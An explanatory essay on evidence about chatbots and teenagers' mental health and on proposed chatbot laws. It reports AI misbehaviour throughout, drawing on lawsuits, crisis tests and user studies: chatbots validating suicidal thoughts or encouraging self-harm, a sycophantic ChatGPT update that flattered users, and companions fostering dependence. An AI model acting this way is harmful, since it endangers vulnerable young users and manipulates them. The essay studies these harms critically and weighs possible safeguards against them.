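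Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe what dependence on chatbots can feel like. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had attributed to 13- to 17-year-olds. Many posters described finding comfort, exploring who they were or practising for real relationships. Others described losing sleep or friends, neglecting schoolwork and being unable to stop. Some felt guilt or grief over a chatbot even though they knew it wasn't a person.

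These accounts show that such experiences happen, but not how often. The researchers searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, then had the software prioritize passages about dependence. Teenagers who get bored with a companion after a week rarely post about it. The researchers also couldn't check anyone's age, though in a test on 1,000 posts, the software was right about 95% of the posts it labelled as a teenager's.

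Other researchers have posed as teenagers in trouble to see how chatbots respond. In one set of tests, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use, and referred the user to help in only 10%, according to Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*. A product that children confide in should handle a crisis properly, so these results bear directly on product safety, but they don't show what a real teenager would have done after reading the reply.

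### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so this came to roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave no separate figure for teenagers.

Among hundreds of millions of people, many would be in crisis in any week and some will tell a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. The invented figures below are for a million users, assuming that 15% of suicidal users mention it to ChatGPT.

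| | Suicidal without ChatGPT | Suicidal with ChatGPT | Tell ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has no effect | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT doubles the number | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT halves the number | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |

OpenAI would see 1,500 users, or 0.15%, in every case. It would need the first column to tell the cases apart, and it can't get that from its own records.

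The count is also uncertain because the software can flag people wrongly, as depression questionnaires do. If 1,000 of a million users were in crisis, and the software flagged 90% of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, it would flag 900 people in crisis and about 1,000 who weren't.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This figure and the previous one measure different things. The attachment figure fits an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Researchers would therefore learn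 little about the people most likely to be affected from an average across all users.

A comparison between similar people with and without ChatGPT would be much more informative. Facebook's launch at one college after another made such a comparison possible, but ChatGPT became available in most countries at once. OpenAI could still learn which version of ChatGPT is safer. Whenever it changes how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, it could give the new version to randomly chosen users first and, a month later, ask consenting users in both groups how they are. To learn about suicide attempts, it would need to work with researchers who can link consenting users to their hospital records.

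### The Garcia and Raine cases

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot that had romantic and sexual conversations with him, and that Character.AI had failed to protect a child. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

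In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to Saha and colleagues, they alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm. That November, OpenAI denied responsibility in court and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

A case like this can prove some things better than any survey, because the saved conversations show what the boy wrote, how the chatbot answered and whether it kept talking when it should have stopped. Researchers who study Instagram rarely have such complete records. A transcript that shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal child proves that its safeguards can fail, which gives the company reason to fix them without waiting for a trial with thousands of participants.

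It is harder to know whether the boy would have lived without the chatbot. Lawyers can argue about it from his history and messages, but nobody can observe what would have happened if he hadn't used it. Population studies of social media at least gave some idea of how much heavy use might raise the risk of depression, but nobody has a comparable estimate for chatbots and suicide.

Lawsuits also provide evidence only of harm. When a chatbot persuades a frightened girl to wake her mother, nobody sues and the conversation stays private. Even 50 well-documented deaths would therefore not establish whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, though they could show that particular designs are dangerous.

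### The missing studies of teenagers

The biggest gap in the research is the lack of a study that follows adolescents for years, starting before they use chatbots much. An August 2026 review found 119 papers on how chatbots like ChatGPT might harm mental health and listed 22 types of harm. But according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the review concluded that nobody knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

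To reliably detect an effect of 0.085 SD, the size of Facebook's effect on college students, such a study would need about 2,200 teenagers in each of two equal groups. Researchers would also need records of what the teenagers used chatbots for, because an hour of algebra is very different from an hour of talking about wanting to die. They would need to measure time with friends as well as mood, since a teenager might feel less lonely each evening while gradually losing touch with classmates.

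The AI Psychological Research Coalition, a group of researchers trying to organise this work, held its first conference at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Prinstein helped to convene it. Organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and put researchers in working groups with campaigners, policy specialists and funders. SmarterArticles reports that Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and conference partner, declared "a public health emergency". The deaths and the failed crisis tests justify urgent work on safeguards, but the trials so far don't show harm on that scale, and they included few of the people Hashad is most worried about.

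In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which may let researchers study the effects of companion chatbots without recruiting a new cohort. They could compare 17-year-old users, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it, and check whether their sleep, loneliness and time with friends diverged afterwards. This would measure the effect of losing a companion, which might be quite different from the effect of never having had one. Some 17-year-olds will also have lied about their age or moved to another app, and researchers would need Character.AI to agree to help them find its former users.

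## Where the comparison with social media holds for chatbots and where it fails

Good evidence on chatbots and teenagers may take years to gather. People who cite social media as a warning don't want governments to wait for it, but they draw different lessons from the history of social media.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made an early version of the comparison in March 2024. *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* lists five features that they think made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality (how fast a message can spread), lock-in and monopoly. They were writing more about public life than about teenagers' moods, and virality hardly applies to a private chat. But they were right that AI companies would face pressure to put advertisements in conversations, since OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT less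 than two years later.

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that a new technology's design and business model are easy to change only for a short time, and that for social media this time had passed before the harms became widely apparent. When she wrote, AI companion companies were still working out how to make money, and children weren't yet deeply invested in companions. She would reuse five kinds of social media law: duties of care, limits on addictive features, risk assessments, minimum ages and parental controls. She admits that early rules might deprive children of benefits that nobody has discovered yet.

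Luca Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, describes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) how social media platforms gave outside researchers access and later withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter began charging academics for data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Chatbot companies now run their own safety tests and decide for themselves what counts as harmful. Belli prefers the European approach to food, where the law defines "safe" and inspectors take samples.

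Haidt goes furthest, telling the Associated Press that AI is "a much bigger threat to children even than social media" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*). He worries most that children will become attached to chatbots and let chatbots do their thinking. His claim is a forecast. The trials so far found that chatbots can cause attachment but did not find harm on anything like the scale he predicts, though they were too short, and their participants too old, to rule it out.

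### The case against copying the rules

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporters that AI's benefits for teenagers are much easier to identify than social media's. A limit of two hours a day, or a block from 10pm to 6am, would also stop a girl from getting help with her chemistry. This is a good reason not to copy the limits in Meta's settlement, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots are safe, because in 2007 Facebook's benefits were also easier to show than its harms.

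The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has a broader objection. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that children's suicides show a need for chatbot rules but argues that legislators are reusing age checks, content restrictions and bans that don't work for social media. The paper recommends that parents mark a phone as a child's when they set it up, so that apps can identify children without checking everyone's age. It also recommends better parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide and more money for research.

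Ambrose has a point about age checks, which burden every adult to find the children. But it is too early to call the other social media rules failures. Researchers have published results from only three months of Australia's age limit, and Britain's hasn't begun. A flag on the phone also protects only children whose parents set it. Ambrose's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" fits poorly with the Stanford experiment in which people preferred flattering models even when those models gave bad advice.

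### Testing the comparison part by part

Slow harms will probably be as hard to see with chatbots as with social media. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes a six-month study in which people often began by using a chatbot for practical tasks and drifted into intimate conversation. Some became dependent or isolated. It also describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental illness, in which patients had improved after two months, but the improvement was negligible after three. A four-week trial would have missed both changes. Sudden harms have become apparent much faster with chatbots than with social media. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI alone faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

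Children came to Facebook after college students, but they have taken up chatbots faster than adults have. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a survey by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found that about eight in ten British children use them, compared with two-thirds of adults. This early uptake exposes children to chatbots' faults immediately, while most trials still study adults, but it also means researchers don't have to wait for enough children to start using them. Even younger children may follow, since Huamani and Ortutay report that companies are promoting AI toys for children as young as two.

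Chatbots change at least as quickly as social media did. JCOTS warns that a chatbot can change so much between 2022 and 2024 that older findings may no longer hold. Facebook could also change everyone's feed at once, but that only affected which posts people saw, while a new model changes how the chatbot responds to everyone. The April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users within days, and OpenAI was able to withdraw it almost as fast. This makes chatbots easier to repair than social media, provided somebody notices the fault. If a company trained its model to respond better to suicidal teenagers, every user could have the improvement by the next morning, whereas Facebook could never make its users kinder to one another overnight.

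The problem of a harmed minority looks much the same for chatbots, since researchers again can't learn much from averages about the few users who have the most emotional conversations. But chatbot users describe their troubles in words, which makes it easier to see how a harm develops. JCOTS cites a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. This sample can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, but few studies of Instagram have had records this detailed.

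Whether company-held data is a bigger obstacle for chatbot research than it was for social media research depends on whether users share their chats. Belli points out that researchers can study a social media algorithm from outside by collecting what it recommends from public accounts, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, sees an advantage in this. Data from one Instagram user includes friends who never agreed to take part in research, while a chatbot user can often download and share a whole conversation. Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, slightly overstates the contrast, because chats can also contain other people's private information, as when a girl asks ChatGPT how to help a friend who cuts herself. Still, researchers who remove such details need only the user's consent to see everything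 the chatbot wrote in reply.

The comparison is weakest on how hard it is for one person to quit. A boy who deletes ChatGPT keeps his friends and his group chats. Masiello notes that this also makes chatbots easier to study, because researchers can test a new design on volunteers without persuading all the volunteers' friends to join.

Chatbots may still trap users in two weaker ways. Schneier and Sanders expected that people would hesitate to leave an assistant that knows them well, especially if they think of it as a friend or therapist, and the protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest that some do. Their reason for staying doesn't depend on other users, so this isn't a product trap, but schoolwork could create one. If half a class gets better marks with a chatbot, the other half may feel they have to use one too, even if everyone would rather go back to writing their own essays. Researchers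 could test this as Bursztyn and his colleagues tested TikTok, by asking pupils what they would pay for their whole school to give up chatbots.

### Twelve years against four

Meta introduced teen accounts on Instagram in 2024, 14 years after the app's launch and 12 years after buying it. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a little under four years after ChatGPT's release. Huamani and Ortutay suggest that scrutiny of social media's effects on children may have pushed AI companies to move faster.

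ChatGPT for Teens restricts content about suicide and self-harm, blocks romantic and sexual conversations, and stops the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings, according to Ortutay (2026) in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

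The gap between how quickly Meta and OpenAI acted almost disappears when measured from the lawsuits against them. Dozens of American states sued Meta in October 2023, and Instagram introduced teen accounts 11 months later. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens 12 months later, while facing a string of lawsuits over young people's harm or deaths (ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026)). Two cases can't prove that lawsuits caused the changes, and OpenAI took smaller steps in between. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, notes that both OpenAI and Character.AI introduced parental controls after lawsuits.

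The lessons of social media are hard to separate from litigation, because lawyers learned them too. Lawyers suing chatbot companies are using the argument about harmful design that succeeded against Meta and YouTube. They may also face a smaller legal obstacle, because Section 230 covers what other people post, and a chatbot's words come from the company's own product.

New products that nobody has sued over would be a better test of whether companies have learned. It would be good evidence of learning if the makers of AI toys tested them for attachment and distress before selling them to two-year-olds, and published the results. If they add safeguards only after a child is harmed, then companies probably made their earlier changes mainly because of the lawsuits.

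Protections that companies introduce quickly can still work poorly. According to JCOTS, research and journalism have repeatedly found that social media companies' voluntary protections don't work as intended. How well ChatGPT for Teens protects young people depends largely on how often the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. Researchers could test its other protections by opening teen accounts and confiding in the chatbot for several weeks.

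### State laws on chatbots and minors

In 2025, California passed SB 243, the model for many other states' proposals. According to JCOTS, the law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and forbids sexually explicit material for users the companies know to be minors. Companies must also regularly remind minors that the chatbot isn't human and, every three hours, suggest that they take a break.

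The break reminder applies a lesson from endless scrolling, which removed the points where people used to stop. But a girl who confides in a chatbot for 40 minutes every night will never see it. The reminder that a chatbot isn't a person may not help much either, since some of the teenagers who described on Reddit their grief over a chatbot already knew that. And a ban that covers only known minors gives a company a reason not to find out which of its users are minors. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators made changes the industry had requested, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

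State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026. By the end of July, 16 had become law, ten of which include provisions for minors. States acted on social media while Congress stalled, and they are now drawing on that experience, but JCOTS identifies several weaknesses. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, no technical agency exists to define them, and attorneys general have few staff to enforce them. Companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes or a user's right to read it.

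The hardest problem is deciding which chatbots a law should cover. In a British survey that JCOTS cites, the most popular "companion" among teenagers was ChatGPT, so a law about companion apps alone would miss most of the use. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A law can instead define chatbots by what they do. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* recommends a June 2026 standard from the engineering body IEEE, which covers any general-purpose AI that imitates empathy to build a relationship with its user.

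JCOTS would go further and have every chatbot start with flattery limited and with imitation of human feelings and romantic conversation turned off. Users would need an account to change these settings. For minors, the intimate features would stay off unless a parent allowed them. There is some evidence from social media that defaults work. When Ofcom tested protective settings on a mock platform, 95% of participants still had them on at the end. But a lonely teenager might try harder to change a setting that keeps him from a companion he already knows.

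### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety measures by a large majority in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. No federal law on chatbots and children had passed by October.

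The table shows what four bills would do. The House has passed the KIDS Act, but the other three had not passed either chamber by August.

| Bill | Main measures | Lesson from social media | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Crisis help for minors, and a break reminder after three hours | People need stopping points | Short nightly chats trigger no reminder |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for under-18s, with age verification | Set an age limit early | Teenagers move to apps that ignore the law |
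| SAFE BOTs Act | Similar reminders, and a four-year study of minors' mental health | Start research early | States lose the power to make their own rules on the same matters |
| CHATBOT Act | Parents can set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications | Give parents better tools | Children with the least involved parents gain least |

The GUARD Act applies Bernstein's argument most directly. She expects weaker opposition to an age limit for AI companions than to one for social media, because companions aren't yet a normal part of growing up. Any harm from the limit would fall on teenagers who use a companion because they have no one else, and nobody knows how many of them companions help.

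States have acted faster than Congress on chatbots. The SAFE BOTs Act has the best research provision but perhaps also the worst side effect, because if it replaced state rules with weaker ones, children could have less protection while the study ran.

People who dislike bans disagree about the CHATBOT Act. Ambrose calls it flawed but praises it for letting parents adjust a chatbot to their own child. Mullin (2026) makes the opposite complaint in the title of *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Parental controls have a further weakness with chatbots. Bernstein points out that social media involves other people, while a child can talk to a chatbot in private, so parents are less likely to find out about use they might want to control.

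Senators introduced at least two more bills over the summer. John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a broad framework for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

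### Britain and Australia

*Growing up in the online world* (2026), a plan from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), would require chatbots to introduce regular breaks for everyone under 18. The government hasn't decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be. In July 2026, it promised to introduce further regulations within a year.

A compulsory break resembles the night block in Meta's settlement in that a teenager can't dismiss it. It might help teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot for hours. It could also cut off a suicidal teenager in the middle of a conversation, so the rules will need an exception for emergencies. A break every half hour would also interrupt homework, which would give pupils a reason to look for a chatbot without breaks.

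The government will also keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexual content and stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. According to the law firm CMS, critics say these measures don't cover general companion apps, where a child can become dependent on a character she invented. The government says that if other measures fail, it may ban children from some services that give harmful mental health advice.

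Laws written with social media in mind can miss some chatbots, as Britain's Online Safety Act does. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and can't generate pornography. A companion chatbot that a lonely child talks to every night could meet all three conditions. When Ofcom investigated the companion company Novi in January 2026, it used the rules on age checks for pornography (SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026)). The government has promised to make all chatbot providers act on illegal content, but much of what might make a child dependent on a chatbot is legal.

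From March 2026, codes of practice under Australia's online safety law require companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material about self-harm away from children, and to check users' ages where necessary. The codes apply the lesson from social media that regulators should act before a product becomes normal. The age checks could prove as ineffective as those for social media, which most Australian children with accounts got past or never faced. A companion could also follow every content rule and still plead with a child not to leave.

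### Monitoring that would shorten the delay

Researchers need access to company data, and companies should not be able to withdraw that access when they dislike the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from large platforms, including non-public data, but Masiello noted in October 2025 that it did not yet apply to chatbot companies. Extending the act to these companies would be simpler than writing a new law, though researchers would need strict safeguards because people tell chatbots things they would never post on social media.

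Regulators can also test products from outside. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes plans to run accounts for fictional 13- to 17-year-olds on social media and record what the platforms show them, along with separate research on chatbots. Similar tests could work well for chatbots after every update. In one set of simulated teenage crises that JCOTS cites, general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22%. If a regulator repeated such a test each month, it would soon notice when an update made a chatbot worse. Some tests should last for weeks, since safeguards can fail in long conversations.

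Data donation can show what happens to real users without a company's permission. But people who volunteer their chats because they think a chatbot hurt them, like the 19 in the study above, will make harm look typical, while people who are happy with their chatbot could make harm look rare. Researchers would reduce this bias by inviting randomly chosen pupils at many schools and recording the age and mental health of those who refuse.

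Cohort studies should begin before most of their participants use chatbots. For companion chatbots, that may mean starting with seven- or eight-year-olds, because more than a third of American nine-year-olds have already used a chatbot. Britain could cheaply study whether teenagers who lose Instagram turn to companions instead, and what happens to those who do. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, is funding studies of the coming social media ban that involve tens of thousands of teenagers. To answer these questions, the researchers would need to ask about chatbots before the ban starts on 26 May 2027.

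Companies could also stagger the release of new features. Giving a companion feature to randomly chosen users first would show how it affects them, but not how it affects their friends. To find out whether teenagers see less of each other because of the feature, a company could release it in half of a set of towns three months before the others. This would resemble Facebook's college-by-college launch, except that researchers could choose the towns at random and ask about loneliness from the start.

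These comparisons would be more useful if companies decided in advance what result would make them stop. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 2% of conversations with suicidal users, and the company agrees to withdraw any update that mishandles at least 25% more than the current version does. It then compares 10,000 such conversations from each version.

| | Mishandled by current version | Mishandled by new version | Chance that the company withdraws the update |
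|---|---|---|---|
| Update makes no difference | about 200 | about 200 | about 1% |
| Update raises the rate by half | about 200 | about 300 | about 98% |

If 0.15% of users have such a conversation in a given week, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, the company would need about 7 million users on each version for a week. Each group would have been less than 1% of ChatGPT's users at the time. People would have to read a sample of the conversations to check the software's count, and the company would need to stop the test early if it found a single dangerous fault.

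The threshold should apply to how well the chatbot responds to suicidal users, since a count of them could rise simply because more of them trusted it enough to speak. Expert testers warned OpenAI before its April 2025 update, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. A threshold fixed beforehand would make it harder to override such warnings.

Governments could set thresholds for slower harms as well. Before a cohort study's results are published, they could announce how large a fall in time with friends would justify restricting companion chatbots, and how small a fall would justify leaving them unrestricted. Researchers have argued for years over whether a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations from quitting social media is trivial or important, and they would have found it easier to agree before anyone knew the size of the effect.
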